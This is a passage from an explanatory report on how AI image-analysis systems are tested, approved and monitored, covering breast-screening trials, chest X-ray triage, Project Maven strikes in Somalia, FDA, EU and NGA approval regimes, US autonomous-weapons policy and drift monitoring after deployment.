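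In the example, an examination tagged as normal has an *e* of 0.9. The 54,000 in the AI group count as 5,400 (54,000 × 0.1), and so do the 6,000 in the control group (6,000 × 0.9). Weighting the other examinations the same way gives both groups 9.6 cancers per 1,000, which is correct. The method gives the most weight to radiologists who used both viewers about equally often, and very little to those who nearly always used one.

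In the real data, the adjustment mattered a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted figures show a 17.6% rise in cancers found (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and no rise in call-backs. The raw counts alone show a smaller gain and a clear increase in call-backs.

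Weighting can correct only for what the researchers recorded. If radiologists also moved examinations that looked suspicious to them into the ordinary viewer, the scores would not capture this, and the extra cancers in the control group would make PRAIM understate the benefit. Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias by repeating the analysis with a sham intervention that could have no effect. They found a difference of only 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

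Some of the evidence depends less on the weights. For example, 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted a prompt from Vara's "safety net" to look again. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed, though the other radiologist may have flagged some of them.

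Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in MASAI. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The rise in invasive cancers was small enough to be chance. The AI group also had 29% fewer grade 3 invasive tumours, which are those with the most aggressive appearance. The study compared many subgroups, so this may also be chance, but a programme would want to check it because these are the tumours it most needs to find.

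Eisemann and colleagues followed some women for only 200 days, too short a time to count interval cancers. They estimated that with autonomous triage, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer call-backs. For the same reason, that estimate leaves out any cancer that the software and both radiologists missed.

### Trials in other countries

Results elsewhere are mostly similar. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, a single radiologist found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with software and 5.01 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined these two studies with MASAI and got an average gain of 13%, with an interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain. It advises against using that average because the three studies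 addressed different questions. Software that replaces a radiologist could easily have a different effect from software that helps one.

Britain's EDITH trial will test two of these roles side by side. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial will randomly assign one product to each centre and one of three arrangements to each clinic day: two human readers, one human reader followed by software, or software that scores the examination first and determines whether one or two people read it. According to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, the researchers have tested four products.

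To succeed, either use of the software must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and cause no more than two extra call-backs per 1,000. Each arm of EDITH would have about 220,000 women, four times as many as each arm of MASAI, so EDITH should measure the rate of interval cancers about twice as precisely.

The trial's final analysis will come in late 2031 at the earliest. The registry entry gave May 2026 as the start of enrolment, but NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced the first recruits, in Cambridge, only in November. Enrolment is due to continue until late 2028, and the final analysis has to wait until the women have had another screening or more than three years of follow-up. The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so for some time the trial may show that software finds more cancers without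 showing how many of them needed to be found.

### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

The clearest recent example of a system that brought patients no benefit is software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested it in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. Five British hospital trusts switched this function on or off at random from day to day, and the team analysed 93,326 X-rays.

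The software cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan whether or not the function was on, and those with lung cancer waited 44 days for a diagnosis with it on and 46 with it off. Treatment didn't start sooner, and the cancers were no less advanced.

The software cut reporting time by 13 hours, but this made little difference to patients who then waited weeks for a scan. A hospital that measured only reporting time would have called the software a success. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, which cut the time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues advise British hospitals not to use the software to reorder X-rays from family doctors.

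The data suggest the software might help more as a second look. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, it flagged 53 whose X-rays the radiologist had reported as normal, and these patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. The radiologist caught 22 that the software missed, and both missed 33. But reviewing every disagreement would take a lot of work. The software's results differed from the radiologists' reports on 28,261 X-rays, and experts found nothing to act on in 21,511. They recommended action in about 5,000. The figure in the paper's summary is 6,750, which seems to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

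Disappointing results are not unusual. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* found 31 studies that measured efficiency after hospitals introduced AI. Efficiency improved in 22, didn't change in seven and got worse in two. The review also lists harms, including longer stays in the emergency department and unnecessary treatment after extra findings.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

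Nothing comparable to MASAI exists for military image analysis. The closest public attempt is an analysis that Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published with The Intercept in November 2026. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's software arrived at an airbase there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the counts:

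| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in harmful strikes from one in seven to one in five could be chance, because the first period had only 64 strikes.

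Even a firm difference wouldn't show that Maven caused it. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. They also took effect partway through the "before" period, so that period mixes the old rules with the new ones.

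The largest gap is that nobody outside the government knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. It may have contributed to most of them or to very few. Shabibi acknowledges these limits and concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, a conclusion the data support.

### The claim that such tools protect civilians

Palantir disputes that its software makes war more dangerous for civilians. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, and that US forces can now win wars in a "responsible, precise" way. This is plausible, since software that combines several sources might reveal a family near a target, and staff could spend the time it saves on checking.

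The public evidence for the targeting software is about output. In remarks broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the war with Iran, one person planned twice as many in two weeks. The Pentagon may hold better evidence, but it hasn't published a comparison of civilian harm with and without the software.

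The two sides may also be measuring different things. If a tool halves civilian deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes, each strike is more precise, yet total civilian deaths rise by half. A study should report both deaths per strike and total deaths.

### What a fair study of strikes would need

The first requirement is a log that records, for every strike, which version of the system was running and whether it found the target, helped draft the target entry or played no part. The US military doesn't appear to have a log it can reliably consult. In February 2024 it struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, and an official said that Maven had helped to choose targets. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in one of the strikes. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, the military later said it couldn't tell whether AI had played a part in that strike.

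The study would also need casualty records from outside the military, because official counts can be far lower. In 2018 US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and judged two credible, according to a document that The Intercept (2019) obtained. The Intercept also reported signs that the command may have been counting all military-age men as combatants. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

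Independent records of civilian deaths don't always show who caused them. After fighting near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025, a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths but couldn't establish which forces were responsible for each, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. Investigators would need the military's strike times and coordinates to match with reports from the ground. The people judging each death should not know whether the strike involved AI, so that their opinion of the technology can't affect the count.

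Official and independent records can come to agree. In an August 2026 report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two US strikes in Yemen killed more than 140 civilians, as Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes. Airwars had already documented that bombing campaign strike by strike.

Few commanders would agree to choose at random which strikes may use the software. But the military usually introduces a system in one unit before another, so researchers could compare changes in the units that had it with changes over the same months in those that didn't. They would have to account for the rules in force, the type of target, the number of people living nearby and whether there was fighting on the ground. An easier experiment would switch the software on and off at random for analysts reviewing recorded footage, as the British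 hospitals did with their queues, though that would measure accuracy and not harm.

A study would also need about 680 strikes with the software and 680 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful strikes from one in five to one in seven. Somalia alone would not provide enough, since the US carried out 104 strikes there between January and the end of November 2026. The war with Iran would, as the Trump administration said that US forces had hit 11,000 targets there in about a month. Researchers with security clearance could analyse the log and the casualty records together and publish the totals without identifying any target.

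## Getting permission to use the system

Permission to sell or use a system usually comes before anyone has measured its effect on patients, or on people living near a target, so the decision depends on smaller tests and on documents. Hospitals could buy the software tested in the Swedish and German breast screening studies before either study had results. In medicine, an outside body has to approve the software before a company can sell it, while in US military intelligence the organisations that want the software approve it themselves.

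| Setting | Who must agree | Main evidence | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medicine | Food and Drug Administration | Comparison with an existing product, usually with tests on stored images | A list of products and a short summary of most decisions |
| European medicine | A notified body that the manufacturer hires | Quality system, technical file and clinical evaluation | The certificate, but for most imaging software no required summary of the evidence |
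| US image intelligence | NGA, through a pilot scheme | The developer's methods for building and testing the model | A general description of the scheme |
| US autonomous weapons | Military lawyers and senior Pentagon officials | Legal review and realistic tests | The policy, but rarely the individual decisions |

### How an imaging product reaches the US market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in class II, for moderate risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Manufacturers usually bring them to market with a premarket notification, called a 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale by comparing their intended use, technology and test performance. Class III devices need full premarket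 approval, which requires clinical evidence.

A company with new software that marks lung nodules would pick an existing nodule detector, show that both have the same purpose, and submit tests in which the new product performs about as well or better. The FDA therefore bases its decision on a comparison of the two products, which doesn't establish that patients do better with either. The older product may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one.

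A manufacturer can make a De Novo request for a new kind of device that has no existing device to be compared with, if its risk is low or moderate. The makers of IDx-DR did this for their autonomous retinal system. When the FDA grants a request, it creates a new device type with its own rules, and later products can use the first as their comparison. A De Novo decision matters more than an ordinary clearance because it sets the standard of evidence for those later products.

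Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude some software that gives doctors recommendations, provided the doctors can check the basis for those recommendations themselves. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that only marks a scan and leaves every decision to a radiologist still needs the FDA's permission.

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices. The software company GigHz (2026), whose founder led an analysis of the 1,430 records up to the end of 2025, reports that the agency's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them (76.5%). The FDA authorised 331 devices in 2025, compared with an average of fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014. These figures do not show how many of the devices hospitals use, and the FDA says its list is incomplete.

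As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. A hospital that wants to use a general model such as GPT-5.5 to read patients' scans therefore can't rely on an FDA decision about the model's accuracy.

### What manufacturers submit and what they publish

Manufacturers commonly test imaging software in two ways. In a standalone test, the software analyses stored images with known answers, and the manufacturer reports the software's sensitivity and specificity. In a multi-reader multi-case study, a group of doctors reads the same set of cases with and without the software. The second test costs much more, but only it can show whether doctors make better decisions with the software. The Stanford X-ray experiment showed that accurate software doesn't always improve doctors' decisions.

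Critics say the evidence behind many authorised products is thin. RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, told the FDA that prospective trials are still relatively scarce and that developers have trained most imaging models only on past data. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for published clinical validation of 521 authorised AI devices and found none for 43% of them.

Diab and Lotter replied in 2025 that the public summaries understate what manufacturers submit. If they are right, a count of missing figures in those summaries measures disclosure more than testing. An April 2026 letter from the FDA gives them some support. The agency said it had put on hold every application it later cleared under one product code, partly because of problems with performance tests, so reviewers were evidently asking for more than the summaries contain.

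Even if they are right, a hospital can't judge whether a product suits its patients from evidence it can't see. More detail about a test on stored images also wouldn't show what happens to patients, which takes a trial like MASAI. The summaries therefore seem to be poor evidence either that a manufacturer skipped a test or that the product will work locally. Before buying, a hospital should ask the vendor for the full test report, including results by make of scanner and by patient group. If the vendor refuses, the hospital should treat those results as unknown.

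### Approving changes in advance

The FDA designed its review process for devices that stay the same after approval, and manufacturers normally have to file a new submission for significant changes. Because developers expect to update AI software often, the FDA proposed in 2019 that a manufacturer could submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

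For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its software on images from a new mammography machine, test the retrained version on 2,000 stored examinations, and release it only if sensitivity doesn't fall. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release that version without another application. A change outside the plan, such as letting the software close cases by itself, would need a new decision from the FDA.

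These plans are sensible, because otherwise a manufacturer might delay fixing a known fault to avoid the paperwork. But they also allow a hospital's software to change without a new FDA decision. An update can shift the scores, as one to Transpara did, and make the hospital's threshold wrong. Before buying, the hospital should find out whether a plan exists, what changes it allows, and how much notice the manufacturer will give.

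### The exemption that the FDA refused

On 22 October 2025 Harrison.ai, the Australian radiology company, asked the FDA to let some manufacturers skip the 510(k) for new products. The request covered software that detects findings, helps diagnose them, or does both, and software that prioritizes urgent cases.

The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, published the terms. A manufacturer would need at least one earlier clearance, a plan for monitoring the product after release, and measures for transparency and training. For triage software, the earlier clearance would also have to be for triage software. For the other three types, a clearance for any of the three would be enough. A company with one cleared fracture detector could therefore have launched software that rates breast lesions for cancer without FDA review.

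By law, the petition would have counted as granted if the FDA had not responded within 180 days, or by around 20 April 2026. The agency denied it on 1 April, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai says the US could be short of as many as 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. Its best argument concerns software that looks for more than 100 findings at once, as a radiologist does, and that doctors in other countries can already use. In the US, Harrison.ai has nine clearances that cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and head scans. At that rate, it would need about 70 clearances to cover 100 findings. Delays in clearance also matter because a chest X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may go unread for a long time.

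Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives the FDA's reasons. The agency said that one clearance doesn't show that a manufacturer can develop the next product well. Finding suitable images, choosing a reference standard and understanding the clinical work all depend on the particular use. Software that searches an image also has to be tested differently from software that scores a spot the doctor has already picked. Two-thirds of the companies on the FDA's list have only one AI device, so a rule based on one earlier clearance would have relied on very short track records.

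The FDA also objected that each manufacturer would decide for itself what monitoring its product needed, and that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate these monitoring plans.

The FDA can exempt a class II device if users would readily notice a harmful change before it caused injury. The central dispute was whether radiologists would notice such a change. Harrison.ai argued that they would, because they see the images as well as the software's output. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown at the time. With a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether an alert was right, and by then the software has already affected the patient.

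The FDA's argument is stronger. Taib's experiment tested almost exactly the assumption behind the petition, and readers caught far fewer of the software's misses when they could see its output. Radiologists who look at every image can still fail to notice that a new version is worse.

Harrison.ai and the FDA draw different conclusions from the same statistic about applications on hold. According to Carey, the FDA wrote that all the applications it cleared under one product code over several years had first gone on hold, many of them from manufacturers with an earlier clearance. The FDA concludes that experienced companies still make mistakes. Harrison.ai, which describes these as all the applications filed rather than all those cleared, thinks the figure suggests that the FDA's demands don't fit the technology. The statistic doesn't show what the holds achieved, so it can't settle the disagreement.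 Harrison.ai sensibly suggests that the FDA should track how often companies remove findings or narrow a product's use during review. If many of those removals followed poor test results, the reviews were protecting patients.

The company now supports easier evidence rules instead. One proposal would make standalone tests the main evidence and drop the reader studies, on the grounds that doctors routinely verify the software's output. But reader studies are the tests most likely to show whether doctors do this. Another proposal would count faster work as a clinical benefit, but in the British chest X-ray trial, faster reports didn't lead to faster diagnoses. The proposal to accept more foreign data is stronger, provided the manufacturer also shows results on American equipment and patients.

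Most of the public comments opposed the petition, although Harrison.ai says commenters broadly agreed the US was falling behind. The petition was the second attempt of its kind. In April 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the first, the previous administration's plan to permanently exempt many of the same products, according to the American College of Radiology's *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510k Exemption Proposals*.

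### Two sets of rules in Europe

The European Union has no central agency that clears imaging software. Instead, a manufacturer hires a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check devices. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on its product.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets the class of diagnostic software by the harm that a wrong decision could do:

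- Class IIa is the default for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.
- Class IIb applies if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery.
- Class III applies if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

A notified body must assess products in all three classes. Some older products entered the market under earlier rules that let manufacturers self-certify, and they can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions. So a hospital should check which rules a product's CE mark falls under.

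For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical files of a representative sample of its devices. This is closer to what Harrison.ai wanted in the US, since it places more trust in a manufacturer whose processes an outsider has checked. It may partly explain why broad imaging products have reached European hospitals sooner. The regulation requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a patient can often learn more about an imaging product from the FDA's summary than from any European document.

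The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. This covers nearly all software that searches scans for disease. The manufacturer must manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically requires that these people be able to stay aware of automation bias. The notified body checks these requirements together with the medical ones, so the manufacturer doesn't need a separate AI certificate.

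The 2026 amendment to the Act set two new compliance dates for high-risk systems. The first, 2 December 2027, applies to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The second, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices such as imaging software. Products on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

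That date may still change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Until August 2028, a hospital that wants logs or a design that supports oversight should write them into its contract.

The AI Act covers software for finding tumours, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, such as software for finding missile launchers.

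### NGA's accreditation of image models

In September 2024 NGA launched a pilot scheme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), for the models that analyse its images. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of the procedures used to develop and test a model. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, Whitworth, then the agency's director, explained the scheme by saying that identifying a target correctly can decide whether the United States is right or has to apologise. He wanted the scheme to become a common standard for everyone in the defence department who builds such models.

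A reviewer who examines the methods can find serious faults, such as test images that came from the same satellite passes as the training images, or a lack of testing in snow. But sound methods don't guarantee good results on a new sensor, and NGA's announcement doesn't specify whether NGA staff run each model on images the developer has never seen. It also gives no minimum sensitivity or precision.

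In 2026 NGA invited companies into a 90-day accreditation campaign for computer vision models. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), the campaign is meant to validate algorithms for national security work, and companies with accredited models could have an advantage in winning contracts because buyers would regard the models as vetted. Ninety days is long enough to run a model over a large archive, but if NGA tested only on new images, the test would cover a single season.

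No list of accredited models appears to be public, nor do any pass rates or test results. Even the agency's market research is hard to access. *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency asked companies about future analysis tools in a notice that only people with a top-secret clearance could read. Some of this secrecy is justified, since opponents could exploit detailed results. But NGA could publish how many models it has assessed, how many it turned down, and whether it used its own hidden test images, without helping opponents avoid detection.

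Secrecy matters more here because NGA manages the development of Maven's vision models, uses such models itself, and runs the scheme that accredits them. It also lists faster adoption of AI among the aims of accreditation. The FDA doesn't make or use the products it reviews. A separate test office with access to the classified results could provide some of that independence.

Accreditation also doesn't give anyone permission to strike. Because the scheme's levels depend partly on the use, accreditation for counting aircraft at an airfield shouldn't automatically cover targeting. A headquarters needs to know both that a model is accredited and at what level.

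### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

Weapons go through a separate legal check. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States hasn't ratified that treaty, but Pentagon policy also requires a legal review. Lawyers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target. They review the weapon's normal use rather than each attack.

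Software that labels trucks in a video may not count as a weapon, which can affect how much review it needs. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo that treats weapons and other systems differently, though it covers only defences against drones. Lawyers should complete a weapon's review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, while systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will avoid extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

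The same memo requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. This discourages officials from blocking a useful defence through inertia, but it also pressures them to approve requests, because refusing takes more work than agreeing.

The main Pentagon policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected don't need this approval.

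This definition leaves a gap for software that recommends targets. Suppose two systems use the same vision model, which mislabels a water truck as a missile launcher. In the first, a drone carrying the model attacks the truck on its own. In the second, the model marks the truck on a screen, an officer approves the target after 36 seconds, and an aircraft bombs it. The directive requires senior approval for the first system but may not require it for the second, because a person selected the target, even though the officer relied on the same wrong label and had little time to question it.

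In US medicine, by contrast, software that marks a possible tumour is regulated as a medical device even though a doctor makes the decision, because a wrong mark can mislead the doctor. The same reasoning applies to an intelligence officer reviewing an image that software has marked with a yellow box.

One reasonable argument for keeping the directive narrow is that almost any software can influence an attack, including maps and weather forecasts, and a senior review of each would be slow and pointless. Extending the rules therefore requires a definition that covers software that recommends targets but not every program in a headquarters. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President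 Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive.

### The 2027 defence bills

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year. The 2026 act orders the Pentagon to set up a team that will write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The framework could cover vision models, but it doesn't by itself make Directive 3000.09 apply to software that recommends targets.

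The House Armed Services Committee proposed in its 2027 bill that the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The text names target development, operational planning and the matching of weapons to targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said planning traditionally involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

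That wording would clearly cover the Maven Smart System's targeting functions. But it leaves most of the content to the Pentagon, which could comply with either demanding tests or a page of general principles.

The Senate committee's version is more detailed. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets, which an investigator would need after a mistaken strike. The Pentagon's test office would check performance in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. But the Senate version largely follows a bill about autonomous weapons, so it is less clear than the House version about software that only advises.

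Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares more specific tests that other senators proposed. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that an AI system used for force has an error rate no higher than that of trained human operators. Maven's early scores would have failed this test, if they measured the same task as the analysts' scores. The rule would still need to specify the images, the time allowed and the kind of error, because otherwise a developer could choose a comparison that people were likely to lose. Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic number of civilians present, which would more directly address the harm that the rules are meant to prevent.

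None of the bills specifies how much time or independent information a person needs before approving a target. A headquarters could formally meet a requirement for human judgement while giving officers half a minute to decide on each target.

The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December, leaders of both chambers were reconciling their versions and expected to release the result within days. Congress has passed this act every year for half a century, so some version will probably become law. As of 5 December 2026, the extension to targeting and planning was still a proposal, and its reach will depend on whether the final text keeps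 the House's reference to systems that "recommend".

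## Watching for decline after deployment

A regulator approves a system on evidence from past images, but the images keep changing after the system goes into use. Engineers call this drift. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or a drone unit moves from desert to jungle. The patients can change too. Vara points out that European screening programmes are now extending their age ranges. What an image indicates can also change. After COVID-19 arrived, a hazy patch on a chest X-ray was more likely to be a viral infection than it had been a year earlier.

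Readers also change their habits. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that the radiologists they followed rejected fewer of the software's positive findings over time, which made them more likely to accept a false alarm. In all these cases, results can get worse even if the system's code doesn't change.

### An update to the X-ray machine

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a test of Mia, Kheiron's mammography software, on three years of past screening examinations from the Grampian region of Scotland. The examinations came from five X-ray machines of the same make and model. Mia didn't change during the study, but the share of women it would have called back jumped on four of the machines, at a different date on each.

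The researchers found the cause in the technical data stored with each image. The software on those four machines had changed from version 1.7 to 1.8. In any month, Mia would have called back between 8% and 13% of women with the old version and between 24% and 39% with the new one. The first human readers called back 4% to 7% before the update and 3% to 8% after it, so their results did not reveal the problem. Mia needed a threshold of 0.27 for images from the old version and 0.43 for images from the new one.

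An average over all the machines can hide a jump in one machine's rate. If one of five equally busy machines goes from 10% to 30% while the others stay at 10%, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 14%.

This failure was easy to notice, since radiologists would have complained when the number of alerts tripled. An update that lowered the scores would have led to fewer alerts and more missed cancers, and radiologists probably wouldn't have complained.

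### A monitoring procedure

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that checks after deployment are often manual and sporadic, and that they often rely on averages, which can hide a decline in one group of patients. A better procedure has five parts:

1. Record the inputs and outputs. For each image, the log should hold the machine or sensor, its software version, the system's version, the score, the threshold and what the reader decided.
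2. Track the alert rate and the spread of scores every day, separately for each machine and each type of finding.
3. Give a random sample of the cleared cases to readers who can't see the system's output.
4. Compare the system's answers with the truth when it arrives, for example from biopsies, interval cancers, sharper satellite images or reports from the ground.
5. Decide in advance what result will switch the system off, who has the authority to do it, and who will read the images afterwards.

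The daily checks are quick and take little effort. If a clinic examines 200 women a day and the system flags 10% of them, the clinic should expect about 20 alerts a day, give or take four. A jump to 60 would be obvious on the first day, but a rise in the flag rate from 10% to 12% would take about two weeks to distinguish from chance.

Measuring accuracy takes longer because it requires cases with known answers. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) therefore describes it as better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring. The hospital should set the limit for acceptable accuracy before the first audit, because once a department depends on the software, its staff will have reasons to explain away a bad result.

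### What alerts can't show

Readers check alerts as part of their normal work, so a hospital can easily calculate the system's precision. But precision doesn't account for the cases the system missed, because they never produced an alert.

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, 490 of which show a certain finding, and the system then gets worse:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
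| Alerts | 1,000 | 600 |
| Correct alerts | 400 | 300 |
| Precision | 40% | 50% |
| Real cases cleared by mistake | 90 | 190 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 61% |

A hospital that watched only the alerts would conclude that the system had improved. It would not know the figures in the bottom two rows, because nobody has checked whether the cleared X-rays really are clear.

Suppose the hospital has experts re-read 600 randomly chosen cleared X-rays each month. In an ordinary month, 90 of the 9,000 cleared X-rays (1%) contain the finding, so the experts should find about six. If they find exactly six, the best estimate is 90 missed cases, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33 to 195. One month's sample therefore gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity, which could be anywhere from 67% to 92%.

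The sample works better as an alarm. After the decline, 2% of the cleared X-rays contain the finding, so the experts should find about 12 in the sample. If the hospital decides in advance to stop the system whenever they find 11 or more, it will stop a system that is still working properly about 4% of the time, or roughly one month in every two years. The hospital will detect the decline in the first month about two times in three, and within two months nearly nine times in ten.

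These figures assume that the experts find every cancer the software missed. Taib's unaided readers also missed some of the cancers that the software had missed, so a real sample would undercount the software's misses. The hospital can allow for this by basing its limit on the number its own experts find in ordinary months.

Sampling is much weaker when the finding is rare. Suppose a screening programme lets software close 60,000 examinations a year, including 12 with cancer. A random sample of 3,000 would contain a cancer only about half the time. If the experts found none, the result would still be consistent with as many as 60 cancers among the closed examinations. The programme can improve its chances by sampling more heavily from examinations that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. But it should keep some of the sample fully random, because the software may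 give a cancer a very low score when the image is unlike those it was trained on.

### Do input checks catch falls in accuracy?

Because re-reading images takes a lot of work, researchers have looked for ways to detect a decline without it. A common method uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then tests whether the numbers from new images differ from those of a reference set. These checks are good at detecting changes in the images, but such changes often don't make the system less accurate.

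Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that detects tumours in microscope images of tissue. They compared images from two new hospitals with a reference set from three others. On two measures, the images from both new hospitals differed from the reference set by about 25 times the normal variation. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital and rose slightly at the other. On a third measure, the shift was larger at the hospital where AUROC rose. The test covered only two new hospitals, but the result at the second is enough to show that a large shift does not always reduce accuracy.

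*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitoring check can raise an alarm even when a classifier's answers have not changed. A classifier's last layer ignores many differences between the lists of numbers it receives, so the team could alter the lists without changing any answer. In all six tests, a check on the lists raised an alarm and a check on the classifier's outputs did not.

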